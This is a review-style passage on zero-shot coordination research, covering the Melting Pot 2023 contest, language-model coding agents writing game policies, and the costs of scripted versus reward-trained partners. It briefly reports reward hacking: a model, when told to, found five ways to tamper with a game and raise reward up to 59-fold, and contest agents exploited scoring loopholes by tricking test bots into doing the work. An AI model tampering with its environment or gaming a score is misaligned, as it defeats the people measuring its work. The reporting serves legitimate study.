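The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* (2023), organised with researchers from Google DeepMind and MIT, invited entrants to advance multi-agent reinforcement learning. The organisers also accepted hard-coded policies and gave them the same tests as trained agents.

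Each team submitted agents for four games. In the final, the organisers placed the agents among unfamiliar bots in 51 scenarios and ran each scenario 80 times. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, scaled so that 1.0 matched the best earlier result. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.0.

A set of hard-coded policies came first, as Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report. It came from a team called Marlshmallows. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes its rules and those of a second hard-coded entry, by a team called monkey_king, which finished in the top six. The main rules were:

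| Game | Marlshmallows | monkey_king |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | Line up at a wall. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line only harvest. | Line up by the river. At step 30, divide the work according to the number of teammates. |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: players collect "cooperate" or "defect" objects, then challenge each other | Prefer "defect" objects. After collecting two of a kind, challenge the nearest player. | Cooperate, but switch to defection after repeated defections by others. |
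| Territory: players claim walls and can remove each other from the game | Identify teammates, claim walls and attack outsiders. From step 70, break through walls to reach more. | Claim the walls of one room and guard it. From step 100, gradually expand. |
| Allelopathic Harvest: players eat and replant berries of different colours | Eat the nearest ripe berry. If there are none, turn other berries red. | Zap green or blue players, plant red berries and move towards ripe ones. |

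The winning rules did not work equally well in every game. Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight teams in each game and found that the winner was the weakest in Prisoner's Dilemma. Its preference for "defect" objects probably explains much of this, because some of the test bots cooperated only until another player defected. The winner was much better at joining unfamiliar groups and at defending itself. All eight teams had low estimated ability in Allelopathic Harvest, so the winner's overall lead probably came from Clean Up and Territory.

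The winner's rules for Territory begin with a secret handshake, in which each agent turns and fires its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as an outsider. When two players first see each other later in the game, both have to fire the beam to identify themselves. Each player has only eight others to greet, so an agent also treats anyone it sees fire more than eight times as an outsider.

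This is the kind of private convention that makes self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners. It raised the score here because only the rewards of a team's own agents counted. In one game, two agents removed the only outsider and then shared the territory. In a Clean Up scenario, the test bots would start cleaning the river once another agent did. The submitted agents lined up to recognise one another, cleaned long enough to get the bots to start, and then only ate apples.

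Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the other players with low rewards, and that this was worse with hand-coded policies than with trained ones. They had not considered hand-coded entries when they designed the scoring, and the teams found loopholes in it. But the hand-coded policies did what their programmers intended. At least one team that trained its agents would have liked to exploit the other players too. MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against everyone else, but its agents couldn't tell teammates from other players in the images they received, so the team trained them to cooperate with everyone.

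Trivedi and colleagues attribute the winner's success mainly to gradual refinement. Its developers watched the policies play, found where they did badly and adjusted the rules. This worked because the games were fairly easy to understand, and they suggest that trained models might have done better in more complicated ones. The final scenarios were also more like the practice scenarios than the organisers had planned, which would have helped any team that tuned its agents closely to the practice set.

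The contest shows that good hand-coded rules can beat trained agents when partners are unfamiliar, even in a setting designed for learning. It can't show how often to expect this, because the appendix describes only two fully hard-coded entries and the teams differed in skill and in the time they had.

### When the game or the partner changes

The main objection to hand-coded policies is that each one fits only one game and one set of partners. Both teams that hand-coded their policies had to write separate rules for each of the four games. The monkey_king team's program read the screen by checking the colours of particular pixels, so a change in the graphics could have disabled it. A trained network might also fail after such a change, but its developers could retrain it with the same program.

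Adding a rule can also mean revising the old ones. Suppose Bob's newest card in the Hanabi example is the green 2 instead of the red 3. Alice can still hint red to Cathy. Bob plays his newest card, expecting the red 3, and the green 2 goes safely onto its stack. Cathy sees that Bob played a green card, so she knows her own red card isn't playable yet. The H-Group calls this a bluff. A programmer who adds the bluff has to change the finesse rule, because Cathy can no longer assume Bob's surprise play has made her card playable. The advanced conventions contain many such interactions. For example, while the team's score is low, a hint of "5" can be an instruction to play the card next to the 5.

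People can set a convention aside when it doesn't suit the situation. vEnhance, a Hanabi blogger, reports that careful players with only basic conventions can get a perfect score in most standard games. In harder variants, however, players can't follow their conventions too rigidly. A fixed program has only the exceptions its programmers wrote for situations they foresaw.

The usual reply is that when rules fail, the cause is easier to find and repair. The documentation for *raikan*, another H-Group bot, lists its known faults. It often gives hints about cards that a finesse has already identified, and it gives a hint whenever it can, even if this forces the next player to discard an essential card. In both cases, a programmer can see which rule to change. The Will-Hanabi bot comes with tools for tracing such mistakes. A developer can load a finished game, go to any turn, and view the bot's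 suggested move and its inferences about each hand.

The evidence for this reply comes mostly from developers' own accounts, and none of them compared the time needed to repair a script with that needed to retrain a policy. The contest winner is the best example of successful repairs. A team called rookie is a counterexample from the same contest. It combined a neural network with hand-written strategies, one of which made its agents turn blue in Allelopathic Harvest so that they could recognise each other. The codes for red and blue were swapped, and nobody on the team noticed until the last day.

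## Policies written by coding agents

A person who hand-codes an agent has to write new rules for every game and repair them when they fail. Language models can now do both. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) divides their use in robotics into overlapping phases. In 2022, language models chose from a set of ready-made skills. Later they wrote programs for robots and reward functions to train them. Most recently, they began to revise their programs based on the results of running them.

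A language model can therefore write either rules or rewards. The main evidence on coordination with unfamiliar partners comes from Chirra and colleagues and concerns rules. Their coding agents write a policy as a program, test it in games and revise it. A language model could instead choose every move itself. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) compared the two approaches in video games and found that programs revised between attempts made more progress in all five categories of game.

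### How a coding agent writes a policy

Each run starts in a fresh workspace. The coding agent receives a description of the game that covers the rules, what each player can observe and do, how players score, and when the game ends. It also gets a template for the policy and a way to run trial games quickly. It gets no suggested strategy and cannot access the internet or the game's source code. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, the coding agent reads the source code before it writes anything.

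The agent's task is to write a policy that will score well with partners written independently. It has no access to those partners during the run, so its official trial games pair the policy only with itself. According to the instructions, a high self-play score shows basic competence but isn't the goal, and the agent should avoid private conventions. The agent has two hours but may stop early. For each revision, it logs the idea, the result, and the reason for keeping or rejecting the change. At the end, it leaves in place the policy it considers most likely to do well with unfamiliar partners.

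During play, the finished program alone controls each player, using only that player's observations and private memory. For each game, Chirra and colleagues repeated the whole process six times with each model, giving it no access to earlier runs. They worded the instructions differently each time so that policies could not match merely because the prompts were identical.

In one log, the model Claude Fable 5.1 went beyond self-play to test its policy for a kitchen where one cook has to signal the recipe to the other. It wrote several alternative partners and found that some could not interpret its signal. It then added a rule for switching to another signal when the other cook did nothing or used the wrong ingredient, and checked that slow partners would not trigger the rule by mistake. According to the log, the policy still could not work with one type of partner.

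The game's reward still guides development when the policy is a set of rules, because the model reads the score, looks for a cause and edits the code. But a single score can be hard to interpret. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote a policy that all ten agents ran, then revised it three times. One of the games was a version of Clean Up, the river-cleaning game from the Melting Pot contest, in which agents also lose a point for cleaning. A low score can mean that too few agents are cleaning or that too many are. With only the reward as feedback, policies from the model Gemini 3.1 Pro earned a total of 1.79 points per step. When the feedback included other measures, such as how evenly the agents shared the rewards, the total was 2.75. In a second game, where the score alone was enough to identify what needed fixing, the extra measures made almost no difference.

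A program can also raise its score by tampering with the game. When Gallego told a model to try this, it found five ways, which increased the reward by a factor of up to 59. The ordinary runs showed no sign of tampering. Gallego's policies received the whole state of the game, whereas those of Chirra and colleagues received only what a player would see.

### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues designed six kitchens to be hard for agents that have never met. There are several possible recipes, and in these kitchens some cooks can't see which one the customer wants. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so a confused pair can finish below zero. The kitchens come in three types, each with a simple and a more complex layout:

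- In Grounded Coordination, a cook who can see the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook. Each press costs 5 points.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the cooks find out whether a delivery was correct. They can use this to work out a signal as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook has to put the first ingredient in the pot and rely on the other to add more of the same.

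Chirra and colleagues compared the coding agents with six learned methods. Most of the learned methods try to prevent private conventions, for example by shuffling interchangeable ingredients during training or by training with a varied pool of partners. The table gives average points in self-play, then when paired with policies from other runs of the same method.

| Kitchen | Plain self-play training | Best learned method in cross-play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
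|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 64 / 46 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 82 / 83 | 152 / 150 | 158 / 130 |
| Test-Time, simple | 145 / −81 | 4 / 7 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
| Test-Time, wide | 194 / −30 | 95 / 23 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 195 / 40 | 162 / 62 | 213 / 211 | 212 / 203 |

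The first two rows show that agents give up some points when they use a signal that new partners can understand. Agents from plain self-play training score higher with themselves than either coding agent does because they avoid the point penalty for pressing the button. They invent their own signal instead, such as an ingredient on a particular counter, which a new partner can't interpret. The coding agents press the button and lose a few points, but they keep nearly all of their score when the partner changes.

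The Test-Time results are the most surprising, because Gessler and colleagues had concluded that these kitchens required fundamentally new methods, since no fixed signal works with every partner. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs solves the problem with rules, fixed before the game starts, for learning a partner's habits by experiment. The informed cook places a marker on a counter and remembers which ingredient the other cook then puts in the pot. If nothing happens for long enough, it tries a different marker. In the other cook's role, the program treats a marker change while a soup is under way as a correction and reconsiders what the marker means.

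GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the other two models in the main comparison, also outscored every learned method in cross-play in all six kitchens. So did three of the five weaker models that Chirra and colleagues tested. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, fell short in at least one kitchen. In the wide Test-Time kitchen, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4 points in cross-play, compared with 23 for the best learned method.

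The designer's instructions also help determine whether a given model writes a policy that relies on efficient private conventions or one that works with strangers. Chirra and colleagues repeated the kitchen experiments with instructions to maximise only the self-play score. More capable models then wrote policies with higher self-play scores, but the scores of these policies also fell further when they were paired with policies from other runs.

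The coding agents also did well in Yokai, a cooperative card game in which two players try to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards, moves one card, and then reveals or places a hint. Players can end the game on their turn if they think the groups are complete. With nine cards and perfect memory of the cards seen, agents trained with plain self-play averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. The best learned method scored 4.8 in cross-play, while policies written by GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.3, 7.0 and 4.7.

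The gap was wider in the harder versions. With imperfect memory, the learned methods scored at most 0.3 even in self-play, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5 in cross-play and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in this version, but over only 25 games, so the comparison is rough. With 16 cards, the one learned method that was tested scored zero, and both models averaged 8.0 in cross-play.

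### Why older models failed

An earlier study involving two of the same researchers reached a much less favourable conclusion. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested an older generation of language models on very small games and found that they coordinated poorly.

One of these games is Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair wins 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side for free, or pay 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game for a small reward of 1 point or less. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice relies on the light, the result depends on the probability p that Bob reads it as she intended. Assuming that he guesses, the average score is:

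10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers have not agreed whether "on" means cat or dog, so Alice should remove the wall.

Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote code for both players, and most of the programs relied on the light. The programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play, 2.41 with other programs by the same model, and −0.51 with programs by different models. Many programs put the words in alphabetical order and matched "cat" with "on" and "dog" with "off". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched "cat" with "off". An English and a German program would fail together even if both used the alphabetical rule, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

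Some programs failed to coordinate even with copies of themselves. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, with a penalty of 1,000 points. Programs written by the model DeepSeek V3.2 averaged −598 points in self-play. A few trial games would have exposed the fault, but the models in this study had to write their code in one attempt, without running it.

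Chirra and colleagues attribute their better results to both stronger models and the chance to revise. To separate the two, they had three newer models write policies in one go, as in the earlier study, and compared these with the policies coding agents wrote before and after seeing the results of trial games. Across ten games and layouts, revision improved the cross-play score over the agent's first attempt in all 30 comparisons, and the revised policies beat those written in one go in 25. In the simple Test-Time kitchen, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69 points when writing in one go and 155 after revision. Access to the tools made little difference by itself, since the agents' first attempts beat the policies written in one go in only eight comparisons.

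Using a stronger model mattered at least as much as revision. Policies that GPT-6 Astra wrote in one attempt beat the best learned method in nine of the ten, all but Hanabi. GPT-5.6 Luna's policies remained weak even after it revised them.

The instructions may also have helped. Hayler and colleagues told their models to aim for high cross-play scores, but the later instructions also warned against private conventions. When Hayler and colleagues tried a similar warning, scores in Cat & Dog rose to 4.55 for pairs of programs by the same model and 4.46 for pairs by different models, close to the safe 5 points. In most of the other games, the warning did not close the gap between self-play and cross-play.

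Newer models can still fail to remove the wall in the Cat & Dog problem when they choose moves directly. As Alice, GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 6 to 11 per cent of trials, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Claude Opus 5 never removed it with little reasoning, but did so in 74 per cent of trials with a lot. As coding agents, the same two models averaged about 130 points in cross-play in the Grounded Coordination kitchens, which extend the Cat & Dog problem over a longer game. Chirra and colleagues did not test coding agents on Cat & Dog itself, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from writing and testing code and how much from the longer game.

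### Giving the agent written conventions

Hanabi allows a different test because players can agree on conventions without training together. Chirra and colleagues gave some of the coding agents the H-Group's description of its Level 1 conventions, including worked examples. The agents had to turn this description into a program, as Will and other developers had done by hand.

The table shows average scores out of 25 in the two-player game. The last column is for the bots trained on records of human games. Each figure in the first row is the best score from any of the four learned methods, and no single method achieved all four.

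| Policy | With itself | With policies from other runs | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With bots trained on human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best learned score | 24.53 | 24.43 | 5.56 | 19.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions supplied | 19.69 | 19.43 | 12.09 | 17.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra, conventions supplied | 21.53 | 21.11 | 19.98 | 17.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 | 19.34 |
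| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions supplied | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 | 18.17 |

In self-play, the coding agents' policies scored about three to five points lower than the best learned policies. Chirra and colleagues suggest this is because a good player has to keep updating its beliefs about the cards over a long history of hints and plays, which is difficult to write as rules. A neural network with memory can learn to do it over billions of moves.

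With the Will-Hanabi bot, the order is reversed. Claude Fable 5.1's policies scored 20.25 points when it was given the conventions, close to the 21.05 the bot scores when paired with itself. Even without the conventions, its policies scored far higher than any learned policy, probably because the model had learned some human habits of play from its training text.

The conventions helped less with the bots trained on human games, raising GPT-6 Astra's score by almost a point but lowering Claude Fable 5.1's by more than a point. Supplying a convention helps most when the partner follows it.

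The agents also learned the finesse from the written description. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's policies gave the required hint on 43 per cent of opportunities with the conventions and on less than 1 per cent without them. Both teammates then played the right cards on 32 per cent of all opportunities, compared with 48 per cent for the Will-Hanabi bot.

### Training a network to follow the code

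Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They trained a neural network in self-play, but added a penalty for departing from the moves that a coding agent's policy would make. The network has adjustable numbers θ, and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = L_SP(θ) + λ L_CE(θ)

The first part, L_SP, is the self-play return with a minus sign, so a higher score means a lower loss. The second part is the penalty:

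L_CE(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a_code | τ)

Here τ is everything the player has observed and done so far, a_code is the move the program would make at that point, and π_θ(a_code | τ) is the probability the network gives to that move. The average covers positions that come up as the network plays. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gives the program's move a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

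The weight λ sets how much staying close to the program matters compared with the score, and Chirra and colleagues used 0.2. The network can therefore depart from the program when another move earns enough extra points. The program mainly influences which convention the network settles on, and self-play then improves the network's play within that convention.

| Policy | With itself | With policies from other runs | With the Will-Hanabi bot | With bots trained on human games |
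|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training without the penalty | 24.48 | 24.43 | 4.41 | 11.64 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.97 | 21.75 |
| Hybrid with Claude Fable 5.1's code | 24.31 | 23.98 | 21.69 | 20.98 |

The penalty lowers the self-play score by about 0.2 points and raises the score with the Will-Hanabi bot by more than 17. Both hybrids score higher with the bot than the bot does with a copy of itself, probably because they interpret its hints correctly and play better than it does. They also have the highest scores with the bots trained on human games, even though the convention text alone gave mixed results with those bots.

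The hybrid's advantage with the Will-Hanabi bot does not extend to games with more players. With three players, the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's code averaged 22.91 and the code alone averaged 22.72. With five players, the code alone did better, averaging 20.91 to the hybrid's 20.03. The hybrid remained stronger in self-play at every table size.

The method also reduces the contrast between rules and rewards by using both. A person describes the conventions in ordinary language, a coding agent turns them into rules, and training with a reward produces the neural network that plays. Because the player is a network, a developer can no longer find the cause of a bad move by reading the program.

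### What the models may already know

Unlike a policy trained from scratch, a language model has read a large part of the internet, so it might have seen these games, or even solutions to them, before the experiment began. If so, the scores would be a poor guide to how coding agents would do in a new game, though the policies would be just as useful in these games.

Chirra and colleagues questioned four models about OvercookedV2 and Hanabi. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens or describe their coordination problems, yet its policies beat every learned method in cross-play. The two Claude models named all six kitchens, but none of the four models could draw any layout exactly. The models did better on Hanabi, earning 83 to 89 per cent of the points for recalling the H-Group's Level 1 conventions, but only 42 to 75 per cent for applying them to example situations.

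These answers make it unlikely that the models copied remembered solutions. Those solutions may still have influenced the code in subtler ways, because a model can use knowledge when writing code that it doesn't produce when asked directly.

A stronger test used two new kitchens, Block Grid and Pipeline Cook. In Block Grid, plain self-play training averaged 90 points in self-play and 31 in cross-play, while policies written by four coding agents averaged between 45 and 69 in cross-play. In Pipeline Cook, self-play training averaged 80 in self-play and 36 in cross-play, and the coding agents' policies averaged between 59 and 77 in cross-play. The agents' success therefore carries over to layouts they can't have seen. However, the rules of the game were still familiar, and the only learned method Chirra and colleagues report for comparison is plain self-play training.

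Two runs of one model share the same training, so they may make the same arbitrary choices, which would help them coordinate with each other but not with other partners. *For Your Eyes Only* (2026) found a similar pattern in a word game. Separate copies of a model could often guide each other to a hidden target through written messages, but pairs of different models consistently did worse.

Chirra and colleagues therefore also paired policies written by different models. In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, these mixed pairs still scored higher than the best learned methods did in cross-play, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the strongest pair. Some other pairs scored lower than their policies did in self-play. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same text, so even these partners are not fully independent. Chirra and colleagues reply that people, too, rely on a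 shared understanding of what actions mean when they work with strangers.

The Hanabi bots are a better check on this point because one is hand-coded and the others learned from human games. But no people played with the coding agents' policies in any of the three games, and the human score in Yokai comes from people playing with each other. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

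## What each approach costs to build and to extend

The most explicit claim that rewards are cheaper than scripts comes from Wang and colleagues. In ZSC-Eval, they rate seven kinds of partner for testing an agent:

| Test partner | Cost | Extendability | Unlike training partners | Diverse | Can match partners in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | High | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
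| Models of human play | Medium | Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Self-play agents | Low | Strong | No | No | No |
| Agents trained to adapt to partners | Low | Moderate | No | No | No |
| Hand-coded partners | High | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random agents | Low | Strong | Yes | No | No |
| ZSC-Eval's reward-trained partners | Low | Strong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cost includes implementation work as well as money. Extendability is how far the partners can be expanded to new scenarios. Diverse partners vary in style and skill.

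Hand-coded and reward-trained partners have the same marks in the table's last three columns, so rewards rate better than scripts only on cost and extendability. Both are qualitative ratings that Wang and colleagues gave to their own method and its competitors.

The categories are also broad, so scripts and human players share a "high" cost rating even though their costs differ in kind. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people for their own study and paid 58.79 yuan for each session of about half an hour, almost 9,000 yuan in total. A researcher would have to pay people again to test the next agent, but could rerun a finished script for almost nothing.

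Wang and colleagues explain their ratings in the appendix. They consider poor extendability the main problem with scripts, because expert rules are hard to write for complex environments. They add that scripts may not be diverse enough, although they mark scripts as diverse in their table. They think rewards take much less work because the designer doesn't implement the policy directly, but they acknowledge that both approaches need human effort and that event-based rewards need "careful handcraft".

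### Where the effort goes

Writing the policy is only part of the work:

| Part of the work | Hand-coded partner | Reward-trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the task | Decide what the partner does in each situation | Decide which events distinguish the behaviour |
| Writing code | Rules, route-finding and exceptions | Event detectors and a training system |
| Setting numbers | Thresholds and probabilities | Points for events and settings for the learning algorithm |
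| Computation | Almost none | A training run for each partner, usually in each kitchen |
| Checking | Look for bugs and situations the rules miss | Check that the partner learned the intended behaviour |
| Repair after a change | Edit the rules | Edit the detectors or points, or just train again |

How the two approaches compare depends heavily on the code a team already has. Wang and colleagues built most of ZSC-Eval on code Yu and colleagues had released, so they didn't have to write a training system from scratch. Specifying rewards would take much more work for a team without such a system.

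A designer may have to choose other rewards besides the points that define a partner's preferences. Yu and colleagues also used reward shaping, extra rewards that speed up learning, when they trained their soup-makers and final agents. In the onion kitchens, a soup-maker earned 3 points for fetching a dish and 5 for picking up a finished soup. Distant Tomato needed three more events just for shaping, such as placing a tomato in an empty pot. Over the final agent's training, the extra rewards fell by only half in Distant Tomato but faded to zero in the other kitchens.

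### Four partners in five kitchens

Suppose a designer wants four test partners for the five kitchens in Yu and colleagues' study. One puts onions on counters, one puts dishes on counters, one puts onions in pots, and one delivers finished soups.

The designer needs a route-finder and four short lists of rules to code the policies by hand. The rules refer to "the nearest empty counter" or "the onion dispenser" instead of particular tiles, so the same programs should run in all five kitchens. Only one of the nine scripts that Yu and colleagues describe is specific to a single kitchen.

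To train the same partners, the designer needs detectors for the relevant events and four sets of points. Yu and colleagues' appendix lists 10 million training steps per partner, and each kitchen needs its own run:

4 partners × 5 kitchens × 10 million steps = 200 million steps

At 400 steps per game, that is 500,000 games. The table shows how both jobs grow:

| Change | Extra work for scripts | Extra work for rewards |
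|---|---|---|
| A sixth kitchen with the same rules | Possibly none | 40 million steps |
| A fifth behaviour | One list of rules | One set of points and 50 million steps |
| 36 behaviours instead of four | 32 lists of rules | A table of possible points and 1.6 billion steps |
| A different game | New rules and probably a new route-finder | New detectors, new points and all the training |

Scripts work best for a new kitchen, while rewards work best when the designer needs many behaviours. To produce 36 behaviours, the designer can draw 36 sets of reward points at random from one table instead of writing 36 scripts one by one.

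These figures cover only the partners. With the soup-makers and the final agent included, Yu and colleagues' full procedure takes about 520 million steps per kitchen and 2.6 billion steps (6.5 million games) for all five. Their main text gives 100 million steps for every policy, which would mean ten times as many training steps for the partners.

Some invented working hours show how the number of partners affects the comparison. Suppose the route-finder takes eight hours and each script three, while the detectors and training system take 40 hours and each reward one, including the time to check the result. For n partners, the hours are:

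Scripts: 8 + 3n

Rewards: 40 + n

Supporting four partners takes 20 hours with hand-coded policies and 44 with rewards. The two approaches take the same time at 16 partners, and at 36 partners hand-coding takes 116 hours and rewards take 76. If the team already has a training system and needs only ten hours for the detectors, rewards take less time from the second partner on. Different laboratories could therefore fairly describe the same method as "low" or "high" cost.

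Random draws keep design work low on the reward side because nobody designs the individual partners. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, point out that a task's own reward can be reused, but the work of designing rewards for specific behaviours grows in proportion to the number of behaviours. The work of writing scripts grows the same way, so rewards then have an advantage only if each one is quicker to write and check than a script.

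### New layouts, recipes and games

An agent that learns in many kitchens from the start can avoid extra training for a new one. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 different Overcooked layouts for training and tested their agent on five the agent had never seen. Paired with a model of human play, it scored higher than the other trained agents in all five. This approach moves the training work for new layouts to the beginning, which makes sense if the designer expects many of them.

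New recipes require more changes to a reward than new walls and counters do. Yu and colleagues used one table of possible points for their three onion kitchens, but a separate table for each of Distant Tomato and Many Orders. Those two tables list the same events but assign them different points. For example, placing an onion in a pot could earn −10, 0 or 10 points in Distant Tomato and −3, 0 or 3 in Many Orders.

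Wang and colleagues avoided some of this work by listing more general events for Overcooked, such as placing "an ingredient" in a pot. That entry covers both onions and tomatoes, which makes the list easier to reuse, but it gives the designer less control than a specific list would, because the designer can't directly reward a cook for preferring one ingredient to the other.

For football, Wang and colleagues needed only a short new list. Limited computing resources were a bigger problem. They say this is why they used smaller groups of training partners than in Overcooked and ran the experiment with three random seeds instead of five.

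Melting Pot is the best evidence that reward-trained partners can be extended on a large scale. The first release, by Leibo and colleagues, had about 85 scenarios, and the version Agapiou and colleagues described a year later had more than 250. Most of the growth came from adding games, since the average number of scenarios per game rose only from about four to about five.

In 15 of these games, players collect objects and then challenge each other, and a payoff table decides the result. Another seven are cooking games with different layouts. A designer can reuse much of the event-detecting code within each group, but the trained policies are harder to reuse because what a player sees and can do may differ between games.

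The growth shows that a team can apply the same procedure to dozens of games, but not how much labour this saved, because nobody wrote a matching set of 250 scenarios with scripted bots. The new games would also have taken work under either approach. Training can also take a lot of computation. Agapiou and colleagues trained each agent they tested for a billion steps, 100 times the figure in Yu and colleagues' appendix for one partner.

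### When a coding agent writes the script

Coding agents reduce the work that makes scripts expensive. Chirra and colleagues allowed two hours for each policy, so six policies for each of six kitchens took at most 72 hours of running time per model. They say that two subscriptions, at about $200 a month each, are enough to reproduce the experiments with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These subscriptions are heavily subsidised, so the same work would cost more at standard usage rates. They also paid about $80 in usage fees for two other models, which they ran only in the kitchens.

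In the example with invented hours, suppose a coding agent cuts a person's work on each script from three hours to half an hour. The total for scripts becomes 8 + 0.5n hours, which is less than 40 + n for any number of partners. Rewards would lose their advantage for large pools of partners unless they also took less time to design.

People still have to prepare the task description, policy template and simulator for the coding agent. Much of this already exists for well-studied games. A team starting with a new game has to build it, but would also need most of it for reinforcement learning.

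Chirra and colleagues asked for policies that cooperate well, so it remains unclear how well the method works for partners with odd habits. *PopGen* (2026) produces varied partners by having a language model write more descriptions of possible behaviours than are needed, then selecting a diverse set and turning them into policies that can play the game. Training with these partners improved cooperation with new ones. The designer no longer has to invent each habit or write a program for it, which was also the main advantage of drawing rewards at random.

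### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can also write event detectors and choose how many points each event is worth. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) takes the optimistic view that people will describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and a model will turn the description into reward code. The same request for "efficient collaboration" could then apply to a warehouse, a kitchen or a construction site.

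There is better evidence for reuse within one kind of task. *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) calls reward design a recurring engineering cost because designers often have to repeat it when the environment or team changes. Urgun had GPT-6.1 Sol develop a single reward program for three Overcooked kitchens. The model could read the game's code, examine recorded games and run trial training. It wrote six programs, and a fixed rule selected the one with the largest average improvement over the game's default reward.

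Urgun then used the program unchanged to train new agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which were not given to the model during the design. These agents scored 58.2 per cent higher for delivered soups in Forced Coordination, and 52.5 per cent higher in Counter Circuit, than agents trained on the default reward. The default reward includes small bonuses for useful steps, such as 3 points for adding an ingredient to a pot. These bonuses normally fade during training, but Urgun kept them constant for both groups, so the agents trained on the default reward may have scored lower than they would have with the usual fading.

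The model also did some of the checking and repair that a person would otherwise do. In one of the three development kitchens, it detected that agents trained on the default reward never used the second pot. With a revised reward, the agents used both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve.

This approach replaces human work with computation and model use. Assessing six programs in three kitchens takes 18 training runs, and the model could request up to 12 trial runs. At about five million steps each, these runs could take up to 150 million steps before training begins in a new kitchen. Urgun repeated the process for a combat game, where the model made 155 calls and read 15 million tokens, the units of text it processes. The resulting reward raised the average win rate in two new battles from 51.0 to 89.9 per cent. A version that gave the model only standard training reports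 reached 84.2 per cent with 18 calls and 3.5 million tokens, achieving most of the improvement with much less model use.

The approach saves work only in designing the reward, since the agents still have to train from scratch in each new kitchen. The agents played only with teammates they had trained with, so the results don't show that the reward helps with unfamiliar partners or produces a varied set of partners.

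In *LLM-Assisted Semantically Diverse Teammate Generation for Efficient Multi-agent Coordination*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that common ways of producing different teammates, such as randomisation, are inefficient because they ignore what the behaviours mean. With a language model's help, they produced behaviours that the other methods could not reach. In their tests on four games, with five unfamiliar teammates in each, the resulting agents coordinated better than the alternatives.

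Rewards written by a language model still need checking. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, often produced code with syntax errors or references to nonexistent variables. They generated eight candidate rewards at a time, discarded those with faulty code, trained agents with the rest, and rejected any whose agents failed the task. Newer models probably make fewer coding mistakes, but valid code can still reward the wrong behaviour. Discovering this usually takes a training run, whereas a fault in a hand-coded script can show up in the first game.

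*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a more direct way to search for a good reward. The method gives the language model measurements of which actions a reward favours and how the reward divides credit between teammates. In most earlier methods, the model has to infer from training results which incentive caused a failure.

### Person-hours

Nobody appears to have published the person-hours needed to build the same partners both by hand and with rewards. The available figures are training steps (Yu and colleagues), time limits and subscription prices (Chirra and colleagues), and model calls and tokens (Urgun). None of these can be converted into the hours a designer spends studying a game or finding out why a partner misbehaves.

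A fair trial would give two groups of equally experienced programmers the same written descriptions of partners and the same tests for accepting them. The organisers would count failed attempts and record computing costs separately. Once the partners passed, the organisers could change the layout, request another behaviour, and then switch to a new game, timing the work after each change. Both groups should have access to coding agents, since few programmers would now write either the rules or the event detectors without one.

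## Partner behaviour that a single reward does not capture

Comparing the effort that scripts and rewards take assumes that either can produce the partner a designer wants. A programmer can make a script depend on anything the program can observe or remember. With a reward, the designer sets only the points the agent earns, so it is harder to tell in advance which kinds of behaviour are possible. Partners who respond to what others do, such as a teammate who helps only when somebody else is helping, are a particular problem.

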